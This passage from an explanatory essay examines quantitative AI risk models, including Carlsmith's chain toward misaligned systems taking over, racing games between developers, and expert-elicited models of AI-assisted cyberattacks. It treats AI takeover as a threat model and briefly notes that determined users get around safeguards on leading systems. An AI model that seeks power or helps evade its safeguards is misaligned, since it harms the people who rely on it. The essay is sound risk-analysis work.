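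If the law prevented 80 to 90 per cent of these deployments, the 0.7 should fall to between 0.07 and 0.14. A larger difficulty is that competition would be as strong after the law as before it. The pressure that makes developers deploy misaligned systems would also encourage them to evade or weaken the law, so the effectiveness of laws in other industries may be a poor guide to how well this one would work. An analyst could include this effect by adding a separate node for competitive pressure, with an arrow to compliance.

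### Do long chains make estimates too low?

Some forecasters distrust arguments like Carlsmith's because so many things have to be true at once. But other critics think that dividing a catastrophe into many steps makes its probability look smaller than it is, an error they call the multiple-stage fallacy.

One way to make this error is to estimate each step as if the earlier ones had not happened. In the racing example, somebody who forgets that premise 4 is evidence of a race will give premise 5 a probability of 0.37 instead of 0.40, and the total falls from 5.1 to 4.8 per cent. The error can be much larger. Suppose that six steps each have probability 0.9 in a dangerous world and 0.1 in a safe one, and that the two worlds are equally likely. Each step has probability 0.5 by itself, so multiplying the six together gives about 1.6 per cent. The true probability of all six is about 27 per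 cent, nearly all of it from the dangerous world. Given the steps before it, the second step has probability 0.82, and the later ones are close to 0.9. Many people would hesitate to assign such high probabilities to events that have never happened.

A modeller can also lower the final estimate by splitting a step into parts and giving each part the step's original probability. Carlsmith gives 0.65 to premise 1, which requires that APS systems be both possible and affordable. Pilditch gives 0.65 to affordable computing and another 0.65 to a viable design, and treats them as independent, so their joint probability is 0.42. Using 0.65 once would raise Pilditch's result from 1.6 to 2.4 per cent.

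The chain rule is exact for any number of steps, so dividing the argument more finely leaves the total unchanged if every number is properly conditional on the earlier premises. Carlsmith included an appendix on possible problems with multi-step arguments. Martin and colleagues suggest a shorter version of his argument that allows a simple check. It has three parts: whether people develop the systems, whether alignment is hard, and whether misaligned systems take over. Carlsmith's last three numbers multiply to 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.25. Anyone who accepts them should also give about 0.25 when directly estimating the probability of an existential catastrophe given the first three premises. If the direct estimate is 0.6, at least one of the estimates needs to change.

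Even with careful conditioning, a chain leaves out catastrophes that bypass one of its premises. Martin and colleagues note that a longer chain is more likely to omit alternative routes. A takeover that never caused $1 trillion of damage along the way would make premise 4 false, so it would not count towards Carlsmith's 5 per cent even if it disempowered everyone.

The bias can also make estimates of risk too high. Some researchers argue that catastrophe will happen *unless* several problems are all solved in time. If there are six problems and each is given a 0.9 probability of being solved, the probability of survival is 0.53. Anyone who underestimates how often the solutions would occur together will overstate the danger. Martin and colleagues add that this version probably rules out "muddling through", in which people avoid disaster without a plan. The workshop participants thought Carlsmith's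 chain leaned towards optimism, but they did not recommend simply replacing it with the reverse argument.

Being less sure of the probabilities in a chain is not by itself a reason to think the overall risk is lower. When Martin and colleagues kept Carlsmith's six values as medians and added more and more uncertainty around them, the median risk fell from 5 to about 0.75 per cent. The mean hardly changed, because a small share of very high products offset the many low ones. The mean is the relevant figure for a decision that depends on the overall chance of catastrophe.

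## Developers and states as chance nodes

Carlsmith's probability that people deploy dangerous systems is partly a forecast of what companies and governments will choose to do. Other models contain such forecasts too. An analyst who gives "the rival races" a probability of 0.5, or "the state regulates" a probability of 0.3, makes that choice a chance node, a variable whose value the model treats as random. Engineers treat a cracked pipe the same way, but a rival, unlike a pipe, can respond to safety measures. It may race because a competitor has slowed down to improve its testing.

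### Chance nodes, decision nodes and games

In the earlier example of three barriers that must all fail, the risk of catastrophe is 0.35³ = 0.0429 with racing and 0.05³ = 0.000125 without it. If racing is a chance node with probability 0.5, the analyst averages the two and gets 0.0215.

A decision node has no probability. The analyst calculates the result of each option, and the person using the model picks the best one. If a single authority could decide whether the industry races, it would compare 0.0429 for racing with 0.000125 for not racing and forbid racing, without needing the 0.0215.

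In a game, several players make choices, each with its own aims. The analyst looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player could gain by changing only its own choice. Suppose a developer and a rival developer face the following invented payoffs, with the developer's listed first.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Developer holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Developer races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

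Each developer earns one unit more by racing, whatever the other does. So both race, although both would be better off if neither did, and the risk is 0.0429. A fine of two units for racing would make holding back the better choice in every case, and the risk would fall to 0.000125. The analyst can calculate this because the payoffs determine whether developers race. If racing were a chance node, the analyst would have to guess how far the fine lowers the probability of racing from 0.5.

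### Who uses the model

The same choice can be a decision for one reader of a model and a chance event for another. Barrett and Baum define a random variable as one that depends on factors outside the model, and a decision variable as one that depends on decisions the model informs. In ASI-PATH, setting up a review board is a decision, while interference by a competing team and a developer's failure to use containment are random events.

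Treating a developer's containment choice as a chance node suits a government or a funder. A developer using the same tree should make containment a decision node, because it would be strange for a company to assign a 30 per cent chance to skipping its own containment and then plan around that number. Executives may still need to forecast their company's behaviour if they expect impatient investors or a new chief executive next year, because they can't settle next year's choice today.

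Regulation is likewise a chance event for most developers and a decision for a legislature. For a single legislator it is partly both, because they control only their own vote. Barrett and Baum say that governments, companies, universities, funders, civil society and AI researchers could all make the interventions in their model, but few of these could make all five. A company that treats "review boards" as a decision node may have no power to create them.

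Barrett and Baum also warn that a review board could overlook secret projects and might have no authority over research in other countries. Creating a board might lead some developers to hide their projects or move them abroad. An analyst could allow for evasion by reducing the board's effect on each kind of project, but would have to guess by how much, because the tree does not include developers' reasons for evading the board.

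### Fixed probabilities for terrorists

Risk analysts argued publicly about this problem after the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) assessed the risk of bioterrorism. According to the National Academies, DHS completed its first assessment in January 2006 and published the report that October. *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008) describes how a contractor, the Battelle Memorial Institute, ranked 28 biological agents by risk, 27 of them natural and one an engineered, drug-resistant form of anthrax. The analysis used an event tree that began with a terrorist group's decision to attack and ran through its choice of target and pathogen to the consequences. Experts supplied a probability for each of the terrorists' choices, as they would for an earthquake or a reactor failure.

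At DHS's request, a National Research Council committee reviewed the department's bioterrorism risk assessment. The committee's report, *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008), describes mathematical mistakes, needlessly complicated models and more basic problems with how DHS had represented terrorists. The committee objected that terrorists watch a country's defences and choose accordingly. In its draft, it wrote that the probability of a terrorist's action "should be an output of analysis, not an input", and recommended that nobody base decisions on the assessment until DHS had corrected it.

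Parnell and colleagues, who had all served on the committee, illustrated the objection with the attacks of 11 September 2001. Experts would have given small probabilities to al-Qaeda choosing the World Trade Center as its target and planes as its weapon. Multiplying these probabilities by the number of deaths would have made the risk seem insignificant.

This argument against event trees is unconvincing because a small product can be correct. A tree divides the probability of an attack among many combinations of target and weapon, so each combination can be unlikely even when some attack is almost certain. The stronger objection is that the tree's fixed probabilities ignore that terrorists choose deliberately. They look for a combination that the defences will miss, so protecting one target can send them to another.

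### The defence of expert probabilities

DHS (2008) replied that it had already accounted for the terrorists' intelligence in its probabilities. Intelligence analysts had discussed the aims and decisions of terrorist groups before giving their probabilities, and they had evidence of what such groups had done. DHS recalled that one committee member, Stephen Pollock, had accepted at a 2007 meeting that analysts could work this way.

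DHS also criticised the committee's alternatives, in which terrorists choose whichever attack does the most damage. Terrorists would need to know which early choices lead to the most deaths, and DHS pointed out that even the US government could not always predict this after a decade of work on its own models. A realistic model would need data on the consequences that terrorists *expect*, and nobody had that data. DHS added that a simpler analysis it had run in parallel supported 75 to 80 per cent of the original ranking.

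These are reasonable arguments for using the assessment to describe the threat at the time, but they are less persuasive for using it to choose defences, which was one of its purposes. An expert who thinks terrorists prefer poorly defended targets gives a probability based on current defences, which is out of date once DHS strengthens a target. The experts could have given a separate probability for each possible set of defences, but a single probability cannot show how they think terrorists would react to a change.

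Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010), in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*, defended the approach more generally. They used a formula that multiplies the probability of an attack, the probability that it succeeds and its consequences. They argued that every probability depends on what the analyst currently knows, and that in this respect there is "no fundamental difference" between a terrorist and a natural hazard or a machine. They also thought that no single method was likely to be enough in such a new field.

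Both sides had a stake in the dispute. Bennett had managed the DHS assessment, and DHS had asked Ezell and another of the paper's contributors, Detlof von Winterfeldt, to survey experts for its reply to the committee. DHS noted that Parnell had spent a year presenting one of the committee's alternative models at conferences as the best solution.

### Accurate probabilities and poor decisions

*How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) answers Ezell and colleagues with a series of small examples. In one, experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood. An attacker who has seen the ranking avoids the top two because the country has probably prepared for them, and the bottom two because they will probably fail. The attacker picks the middle one, so the attacks the experts ranked as most likely never happen.

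In another example, an attacker has no idea what will work and tries whatever the defender's analysis ranks as most likely to succeed. Any ranking would then come true, so the experts could have produced an equally accurate one at random.

Both examples require the attacker to see the analysis. Governments can keep a bioterrorism assessment secret, but forecasts of AI races are often public. If a government reads a forecast that a rival state will almost certainly race, it may start its own programme, and the rival may then race in response.

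Secrecy doesn't solve the problem, because an attacker can also do research. Brown and Cox imagine two attacks, A and B, which would succeed with probabilities 0.3 and 0.6. A successful attack on an undefended target kills a million people. The defender can protect one target heavily, cutting deaths there to 100,000, or both lightly, cutting deaths at either to 200,000. An attacker who knows only the two probabilities chooses B, so the defender should protect B's target heavily.

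But suppose the attacker can discover in advance whether B will work. With probability 0.6 it will, and the attacker uses it. Otherwise the attacker tries A, which succeeds with probability 0.3. Protecting B heavily now saves an expected 540,000 lives, while protecting both lightly saves 576,000. The defender's original probabilities were correct but led to the wrong decision because the attacker acted on better information.

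Brown and Cox also consider an attacker who can find out whether each attack will work and who uses A if both would work. Their numbers imply the following expected deaths.

| What the attacker can find out in advance | Heavy protection of B | Light protection of both |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing useful | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B will work | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether each attack will work | 342,000 | 144,000 |

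Brown and Cox recommend a robust decision when the defender doesn't know what the attacker can find out. A robust decision is the option whose worst case is least bad, which here is light protection of both targets. But if the attacker can't find out anything useful, this option doubles the expected deaths from 60,000 to 120,000.

They are wrong to say that the defender's risk is lowest if the attacker can research both attacks. That attacker sometimes gives up, and attacks in only 72 per cent of cases, but all of those attacks succeed. An attacker who can't do research always attacks but succeeds only 60 per cent of the time, so research makes successful attacks more common even though it reduces the number of attempts.

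A long record of past attacks can also mislead a defender. Brown and Cox invent the following record of successes out of all attempts.

| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Elite attackers | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary attackers | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All attackers | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

B works better than A for both groups of attackers. A has the better overall record only because elite attackers usually chose it, so a defender who sees only the bottom row will think that A is about four times as likely to succeed. If the defender strengthens its protection against A and the attackers switch to B, the attackers' success rate roughly doubles within each group.

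A regulator of AI companies could make the same mistake. If careful developers prefer one way of releasing their systems, that method will have a good safety record. Requiring careless developers to use it would not necessarily make their safety record as good.

### Deriving an opponent's behaviour

Parnell and colleagues proposed three kinds of model in which the analyst works out what terrorists would do instead of asking experts for a probability. The first treats the choices of terrorists and the US government as decisions, and everything else as uncertain. The second has three steps: the government invests in defences that terrorists can see, the terrorists choose an attack, and the government responds with the resources it has. The third is a game with random consequences. In *Intelligent Adversary Risk Analysis* (2009), Parnell, Smith and Moxley developed a model along these lines,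 which covers the defender's choices before and after an attack and the attacker's choices in between, and demonstrated it on a bioterrorism problem with invented data.

Such a model needs to know what the attacker wants, which is where DHS had found the committee's proposals weakest. Adversarial risk analysis is an attempt to do without that knowledge. Rios, in *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling*, a set of slides, gives the DHS assessment as a motivation and complains that it treated the government's own decisions as random too. The method advises one side only:

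1. The analyst lists what the opponent might want and believe, with a probability for each possibility.
2. A computer draws one combination and finds the opponent's best choice in response to each action that the advised side could take.
3. After many draws, the share in which the opponent makes a given choice becomes the probability of that choice.
4. The advised side picks the action with the best expected result.

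The opponent's choice is still a chance node for the advised side, but its probabilities now come from the opponent's possible motives and can differ for each action the advised side is considering.

### A rival that responds

Suppose a developer responds by halving the failure rate of one of the three barriers, both with and without racing. If the probability of racing stays at 0.5, the risk also halves, from 0.0215 to 0.01075.

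Now suppose the rival decides whether to race, and the developer has to keep up if it does. The developer doesn't know how much the rival values being first, but thinks any value from 0 to 10 is equally likely. Racing takes 1 unit of value from the rival and raises its chance of being first by 0.2, so it races if it values being first at more than 5. That gives the original probability of 0.5.

If the developer has to delay its own release to improve the barrier, racing becomes more attractive to the rival. Racing might raise the rival's chance of being first by a third, in which case the rival races if being first is worth more than 3, which has probability 0.7. The developer might instead offer to share the improvement if both companies accept the same testing period. If racing adds only a seventh to the rival's chance under that arrangement, the probability of racing falls to 0.3.

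| Case | Probability of racing | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| No improvement | 0.5 | 0.0215 |
| Improvement, rival does not respond | 0.5 | 0.01075 |
| Improvement, rival races more | 0.7 | 0.0150 |
| Improvement, rival calms down | 0.3 | 0.0065 |

The same improvement therefore cuts the risk by 30, 50 or 70 per cent, depending on how the rival responds. If the rival became certain to race, the risk would be 0.0214, and almost all of the benefit would be lost.

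If a smaller improvement cut the barrier's failure rate by only a quarter but still raised the probability of racing to 0.7, the risk would rise to 0.0225. An analyst who held the probability of racing at 0.5 would report a fall to 0.0161 and recommend the improvement.

### Diagrams with several players

*Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games* (Koller and Milch, 2003) extends influence diagrams to cases with several decision-makers. Each decision node belongs to a particular player, as does each measure of how good the outcome is. An arrow into a decision shows what the player knows when choosing. A player's decision rule specifies what it will do given each possible observation, and the analyst looks for a set of rules that forms a Nash equilibrium.

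The diagram can also make the game easier to solve. In some games, one player's best rule doesn't depend on the other's, so the analyst can work out that rule first and then treat that player's decision as a chance node. When each player's best rule depends on the other's, the analyst has to solve for both together.

*Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) adds causal meaning to the arrows, so an analyst can ask what would happen if somebody changed part of the game. The answer depends on whether the players learn about the change before they choose their decision rules. If the developer improves the barrier in secret, the rival has no reason to change its plans, and the risk is 0.01075. If the developer announces the improvement first, the analyst has to solve the game again and may get 0.0150 or 0.0065.

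A fixed probability of racing is therefore the right assumption when the rival doesn't notice a change or learns about it too late to respond. The assumption is least suitable for laws, treaties and published safety policies, which are rarely secret and are the changes that governments most often consider.

### A race derived from incentives

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a small game in which the amount of caution follows from the players' incentives. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The probability that the winner's AI avoids disaster equals the winner's safety level.

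A team gets 1 if it wins without a disaster, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins safely, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it finds a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that there are two teams and that each knows how capable the other is. The leader is ahead by an amount Δ and chooses safety level s. If the other team lets the leader win, it can expect s × (1 − e). It could win instead by cutting its own safety to just under s − Δ, which would also be roughly its expected payoff. It will do this if

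s − Δ > s × (1 − e), which is the same as s > Δ/e.

The leader can therefore choose a safety level of up to Δ/e, capped at 1. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, it chooses 0.4, and the probability of disaster is 0.6. Halving the enmity raises the safety level to 0.8 and cuts the probability of disaster to 0.2. If the lead is zero, the leader takes no precautions, however capable it is.

Armstrong and colleagues found that more teams and more enmity can both increase the danger and, more surprisingly, that more information can too. Suppose two teams have e = 1 and capabilities that are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. If neither team knows any capabilities, including its own, each chooses a safety level of 0.5, so the probability of disaster is 0.5. If both know all the capabilities, they take fewer precautions the closer the race is. The average lead is a third, so the average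 probability of disaster is two thirds.

An analyst who modeled racing as a chance node could not have found this result, because such a node doesn't connect what the teams know to what they do. However, the result depends on the strong assumptions that the winner takes everything, that the teams know exactly how much each precaution would slow them down, and that no government can step in. The model is therefore evidence that publishing companies' capabilities could make a race more dangerous, but weaker evidence that doing so would.

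### Two developers as parents of each other

Anthropic's February 2026 safety policy makes the company's caution depend on its rivals. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026), the company dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

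Under the old pledge, a Bayesian network would need only one arrow into "Anthropic pauses", from "safeguards are adequate". The new policy adds an arrow from Anthropic's lead over its competitors, which depends on whether they have slowed down. If a competitor adopts the same policy, its decision to pause depends on its own lead, and therefore on what Anthropic does. Each company's choice then influences the other's, which creates a loop that a Bayesian network does not allow.

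An analyst could remove one of the arrows, for example by assuming that the competitor decides first and ignores Anthropic. The analyst could also make both choices depend on a shared condition, such as the intensity of the race. The two companies would then tend to act alike, but a change in one company's policy would have no effect on the other. A game needs no arrow between the choices, because each company's payoff can depend on both.

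A game may have more than one equilibrium, though. Suppose racing against a rival who holds back is worth 2 instead of 4 in the payoff table for the two developers. Each developer now prefers to hold back if the other does, and to race if the other races. Both holding back is an equilibrium, with a risk of 0.000125, and so is both racing, with a risk of 0.0429. The payoffs don't determine which will happen, so the analyst still needs a probability for whether the companies come to trust each other.

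Taken literally, a policy based on having a lead could also keep companies from reaching the safer equilibrium. Two evenly matched companies would both carry on because neither is ahead, even if each would gladly stop provided the other did. Armstrong and colleagues' model has the same feature, because a team's caution in it depends entirely on its lead and its enmity.

### When a fixed probability is good enough

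An outsider who doesn't know why a government acts as it does can still have a reasonable view of how likely it is to regulate AI. A chance node represents that view as a probability, without requiring an explanation of the government's choice. It also requires no theory of rationality. Governments and companies contain factions that want different things, and they sometimes act out of habit or by mistake, so a model in which they always choose their best option can give precise but wrong predictions.

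Game models also require guesswork. Instead of estimating the probability of a race, an expert has to estimate how much each company values finishing first. Brown and Cox cite research in which experts' forecasts of what nations and political leaders would do were slightly less useful than random guesses. They use this to argue against expert probabilities, but it is also a reason to doubt claims about these actors' payoffs. Jackson and colleagues say that current risk models can't handle the number of variables in AI risk or how they interact over time, and a game that included every major developer and government would add more variables and interactions.

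However, a fixed probability can make a choice look like an event outside anyone's control. A minister who reads that racing has a probability of 0.5 may prepare for a race as if for a storm, although the minister's own government may be funding one of the racers. A fixed probability also leaves out reactions to safeguards, and the three barriers show that a reaction can remove most of a safeguard's benefit or add to it. Models of AI-assisted cyberattacks that assume a fixed number of attackers have a similar weakness.

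How much this matters depends on how people use the model. An insurer estimating next year's risk loses little by treating racing as random if no developer will notice what the insurer does. A large developer or a government comparing policies can't easily defend a fixed probability of racing, because its rivals will be watching what it does.

Such a user can keep the chance node and still allow for reactions without solving a game. The analyst draws an arrow from the user's decision to the rival's choice and asks experts how likely the rival is to race if the policy is adopted and if it isn't. In the three-barrier example, the experts would have to estimate the 0.7 as well as the 0.5. Experts who give the same number for both cases are claiming that the rival won't react, and a critic can ask them why.

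## Where the numbers come from

The probabilities in most of the AI risk models so far are the modelers' own judgments. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (December 2025), Murray, Barrett and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI set out a more systematic procedure that combines past data, AI systems' test scores and structured questioning of experts. They published it alongside nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks.

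Each cyber model estimates the damage to expect in a year, in US dollars, as a product of four factors:

expected damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 groups each attack ten times a year, 4 per cent of attacks succeed, and each success costs the victim $500,000. The expected damage is $10 million a year. If AI brings in 10 more groups, lets each group attack 12 times a year, raises the success rate to 6 per cent and raises the damage per success to $600,000, the expected damage rises to $25.9 million a year, about 2.6 times as much, although no single factor has grown by more than half.

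### Six steps from a scenario to an estimate

The team first choose scenarios, each of which combines an attacker, a target and a type of attack. Their categories allow 560 combinations for cyberattacks. They discard the rare and unrealistic ones and favour those in which AI is likely to help. The think tank RAND's scale for attackers runs from OC1 (amateurs) to OC5 (the most capable states).

Next they split each scenario into the four factors, and split the probability of success further using MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of 14 tactics such as gaining initial access and moving to other machines in the network. A tactic counts as a step only if failing at it would end the attack, so an AND gate joins the steps. Each step the attacker completes is a direct failure for the defender. Within a tactic, an OR gate joins methods the attacker can try one after another, and a "CHOICE" gate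 joins methods when the attacker can try only one of them.

The third step is a baseline, the risk if AI gave attackers no real help. The team take it from police and government figures, security companies' reports and past cases, and an expert reviews each model. To test one reviewer, the team secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities he was checking, along with the reasoning for them, and he objected to all three. This is encouraging, though it shows only that he could spot deliberate errors.

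The underlying data are poor because attackers say little about their failures and victims often keep quiet to protect their reputation. The baseline may also include some help from AI. It is supposed to describe a world in which AI could not solve even the easiest test task the team use, but their evidence is that GPT-4o solved "only" 12.5 per cent of one test's tasks in May 2024. If some of the attacks in the data already involved useful AI, the models understate how much AI adds.

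The fourth step is to choose indicators of what an AI system can do. The researchers looked at two dozen cybersecurity benchmarks and rejected all but two, often because the tests were multiple-choice or relied on another AI for scoring. The first of the two, Cybench, has 40 tasks from hacking competitions, which the researchers rank by how long the fastest human team took. The second, BountyBench, has 40 real software vulnerabilities from programmes that pay people to find them.

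The fifth step connects test scores to the factors. The team pick about five tasks of increasing difficulty from a benchmark. For each task, they ask experts to estimate what value a factor would have if attackers had an AI that could reliably solve that task and every easier one but usually failed at harder ones. Each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies in that range. The experts follow a procedure called IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), in which they answer privately, discuss their reasons as a group and then answer again.

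Finally, the team fit a curve to each answer. For probabilities they use the beta distribution, which cannot go below 0 or above 1. For quantities they use a related curve with a lower limit *a*, a most likely value *m* and an upper limit *b*, whose average is

(a + 4m + b) / 6.

If the most likely number of attacking groups is 50 and the limits are 20 and 200, the average is 70. A computer then picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's curves and calculates the expected damage. Repeating this many times gives a range of results, which could support a claim such as "if an AI scores above this level, we are 90 per cent confident that expected annual damage exceeds $1 billion".

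That range describes how unsure the experts are about the average, not how much damage can vary from year to year, so a minister who fears a single disastrous year still lacks the relevant number. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method probably underestimates the total where rare, enormous attacks cause much of the harm, and they recommend modeling those attacks separately.

### Nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks

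*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine scenarios. It compares the baseline with two levels of AI capability: the best available in October 2025, when the leading scores were 55 per cent on Cybench and 12.5 per cent on BountyBench, and a "saturated" level, at which an AI can reliably solve every task in both benchmarks.

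| Attacker level | Attack | Expected damage with the AI of October 2025, compared with the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Phishing to redirect invoice payments | higher (largest increase) |
| OC2 | Data theft with purchased passwords, then extortion | higher |
| OC2 | Theft of login details to sell to other criminals | higher |
| OC3 | Flooding a company's systems with traffic | higher |
| OC3 | Ransomware against a small company | higher |
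| OC3 | Ransomware against a large company | lower |
| OC4 | Sabotage of a small infrastructure site | higher |
| OC4 | Sabotage of a large infrastructure site | higher |
| OC5 | State espionage | lower |

At the saturated level the estimates rise again. The paper expresses each increase as a multiple of the baseline and gives the middle half of the simulated results as the interval. For ransomware against small companies, the one scenario that human experts estimated, the average is above the interval because a minority of very high estimates raise it. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers and consider the comparisons between scenarios more useful.

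The two decreases come partly from the way the method handles uncertainty. Language models simulating experts produced the estimates for eight scenarios, including these two. Their stated reasoning was that the AI of 2025 would mislead or hinder skilled attackers, but their ranges also tended to be narrower and more symmetric than the baseline. Suppose the baseline damage from an attack is most likely $1 million, with limits of $200,000 and $10 million. The average is $2.4 million. If a simulated expert raises the most likely value to $1.1 million but sets the limits at $800,000 and $1.4 million, the average falls to $1.1 million. The modeled damage then falls by more than half, even though the change in the most likely value was meant to show that AI makes attacks slightly more damaging.

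The phishing result also needs care because phishing depends on deceiving people, which neither benchmark measures. The simulated experts had to infer an AI's skill at writing persuasive emails from its skill at hacking competitions. They may well be right that AI already helps with such emails, but the benchmark score is weak evidence for that.

### Which factors drive the increase

The paper divides an increase among the factors using Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing credit. Because the model multiplies its factors, each one's share depends on the logarithm of its growth. In the invented example, the success rate grew by 50 per cent and the other three factors by 20 per cent each, so the success rate accounts for 43 per cent of the increase and each of the others for 19 per cent.

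None of the four factors is the main driver across all nine models, and the number of attempts per attacker is not the largest driver in any of them. The simulated experts, when asked for their reasons, mentioned a greater risk of detection by the police and a lack of infrastructure for more attacks. Policing therefore affects the results only as part of the experts' reasoning for an estimate.

It is also unclear which steps of an attack AI helps with most. The paper's summary lists execution, impact and initial access. Its results section adds lateral movement and privilege escalation, but also reports that the models show no consistent pattern. The abstract reports a systematic increase in the targets that attackers can reach, but the body reports no clear sign of this for ransomware and mixed evidence for infrastructure.

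### What policy can change in these models

The benchmark scores are the only root nodes in the networks, so AI ability is the only upstream condition that a user can vary directly. The numbers of attackers and attempts are inputs that depend on it. To find out what a new law would achieve, a government has to decide which inputs the law changes and by how much, then enter the new values.

Suppose a ban on ransom payments reduces the damage per attack by 20 per cent and also makes crime less profitable, which reduces the number of attackers by 40 per cent. Expected damage falls to 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 of its previous level, a drop of 52 per cent. A user who thinks only of the payments will change only the damage per attack and report a drop of 20 per cent. The model will not reveal the omission, because it has no arrow from profit to the number of attackers.

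Murray and colleagues point out a similar missing link between the success rate and the number of attackers. More people will probably attempt an attack if it works more often, but the simulation draws the two separately. For example, there might be 20 attackers who succeed 2 per cent of the time or, equally likely, 100 who succeed 10 per cent of the time. If each attacker tries once, the average number of successes is 5.2. Multiplying the average number of attackers by the average success rate gives only 3.6.

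The models also assume that attackers have complete access to the AI's dangerous abilities, because determined users can still get around the safeguards on leading systems. They therefore leave out the filter in the cyberattack example and the theft of a model's weights. Murray and colleagues suggest adding the probability that an attacker gets unrestricted access. Racing between developers could raise that probability by rushing the work on safeguards, and could also mean that an AI reaches a given score sooner. The present models don't include either effect.

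The baseline reflects defenders' existing protections, but the models leave out new defences they might adopt in response to AI. The paper justifies this by arguing that attackers are likely to adopt AI faster than defenders. That is a reasonable assumption for a warning about the near future, but it makes the saturated estimates hard to interpret, because defenders would have the same or similar AI by then.

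### A network that includes defences

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, January 2026) proposes a Bayesian network in which defences have their own nodes. The network is meant to test whether AI has crossed a risk threshold, the point at which a risk becomes intolerable.

The numbers start from the thresholds that AI companies already publish. Most are yes-or-no conditions on what a model can do, and many use words such as "meaningful" or "significant" without giving a baseline for comparison. Magic is more exact and sets a threshold at a tenfold reduction in the cost of certain attacks. The final node of the proposed network would give the probability of each risk level (low, medium, high or intolerable), and analysts would update it as new test results and incident reports arrived.

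AI crosses the paper's sample threshold if it changes attackers' methods so much that defenders cannot keep up, or if it causes a "rapid or dramatic shift in the threat landscape". "Dramatic" is no clearer than "meaningful", and Jackson and colleagues concede that their threshold keeps some of the faults they criticise. They expect the nodes beneath it to make it precise.

Their example is phishing. The network has nodes for the attacker, such as the AI's command of language, and for the defender, such as email filtering. The outcome is whether an employee opens a malicious email. They cite an experiment by Heiding and colleagues in which 54 per cent of recipients clicked on links in messages that an automated AI system had researched and written, compared with 12 per cent for traditional phishing. The same study shows why the defensive nodes matter, because it found that a language model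 could detect 97.25 per cent of phishing messages without false alarms. If every company used such a detector, and the messages it missed were no more convincing than the rest, only 0.0275 × 0.54, or about 1.5 per cent, of the AI's messages would get a click.

Both conditions are doubtful. Messages that fool a detector may also be the ones that fool people, and many organisations will not install the detector or maintain it. A network can represent the first problem with an arrow between the two nodes, and the second with another node for how widely organisations use the detector. A model with a single number for "the email works" combines all these factors in that number.

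The paper quantifies very little of this. Jackson and colleagues call their network illustrative and report no estimate of phishing risk or of the probability that AI has crossed the threshold. They tried small "toy" networks and found plenty of published information, but say that extracting and combining it would take much more work. They also say that no standard method exists for turning AI evaluation results into probabilities.

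They do explain how a network could combine opinion with data. An expert's estimate counts as a set of imaginary observations, and the more confident the expert, the larger the set. Suppose an expert thinks that 30 per cent of employees would open a certain kind of email and that this opinion deserves the weight of 10 cases. A trial then finds that 20 out of 40 employees open it. The new estimate is (3 + 20) / (10 + 40) = 46 per cent. If the opinion had the weight of 100 cases, the new estimate would be (30 + 20) / (100 + 40) = 36 per cent.

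Field data need as much interpretation as opinions do. Phishing attacks recorded by an industry group rose by 311 per cent between the second quarters of 2020 and 2025. An analyst who attributed the whole rise to AI would assign to one node the effects of everything else that changed in those five years. Jackson and colleagues warn that companies selling security products may overstate threats, and recommend combining several kinds of source.

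The SaferAI models are also Bayesian networks, so they could include such defensive nodes, but this would require more estimates. For the small-company ransomware model, each expert already had to consider ten factors at five levels of AI ability, which makes 50 estimates. That number would double to 100 if every estimate also depended on whether the target had a good AI filter.

### How much the experts disagree

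For that ransomware model, Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The experts differed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. This is partly because a probability cannot exceed 1, while the number of attackers has no upper limit. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable.

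The team also checked whether experts were less confident when they disagreed with the group. For each expert, they calculated the correlation between the width of the ranges given and the distance of the best guesses from the group average. A value near 1 means that the expert gave wider ranges when further from the average. The nine values ran from 0.08 to 0.8, with an average of 0.38, so some experts were about as confident when they were far from the average as when they were close to it. That is not always a mistake, since one expert may know something the others do not, but it would be surprising if the same experts always did.

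Some answers look like plain errors. One expert gave a value a third of the baseline the team had supplied, apparently without taking the baseline into account. Another gave the same estimate for every level of AI ability. Each of the nine experts supplies a ninth of the simulated results, so a single misreading can noticeably affect the average.

A facilitated discussion should catch some of these slips, which is one reason for asking twice. The discussion may also pull people towards a confident speaker, although they give their second answers in private. The reviewers of the baselines face a related problem, because they see a finished model and might have produced quite different numbers from scratch.

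### Language models in place of experts

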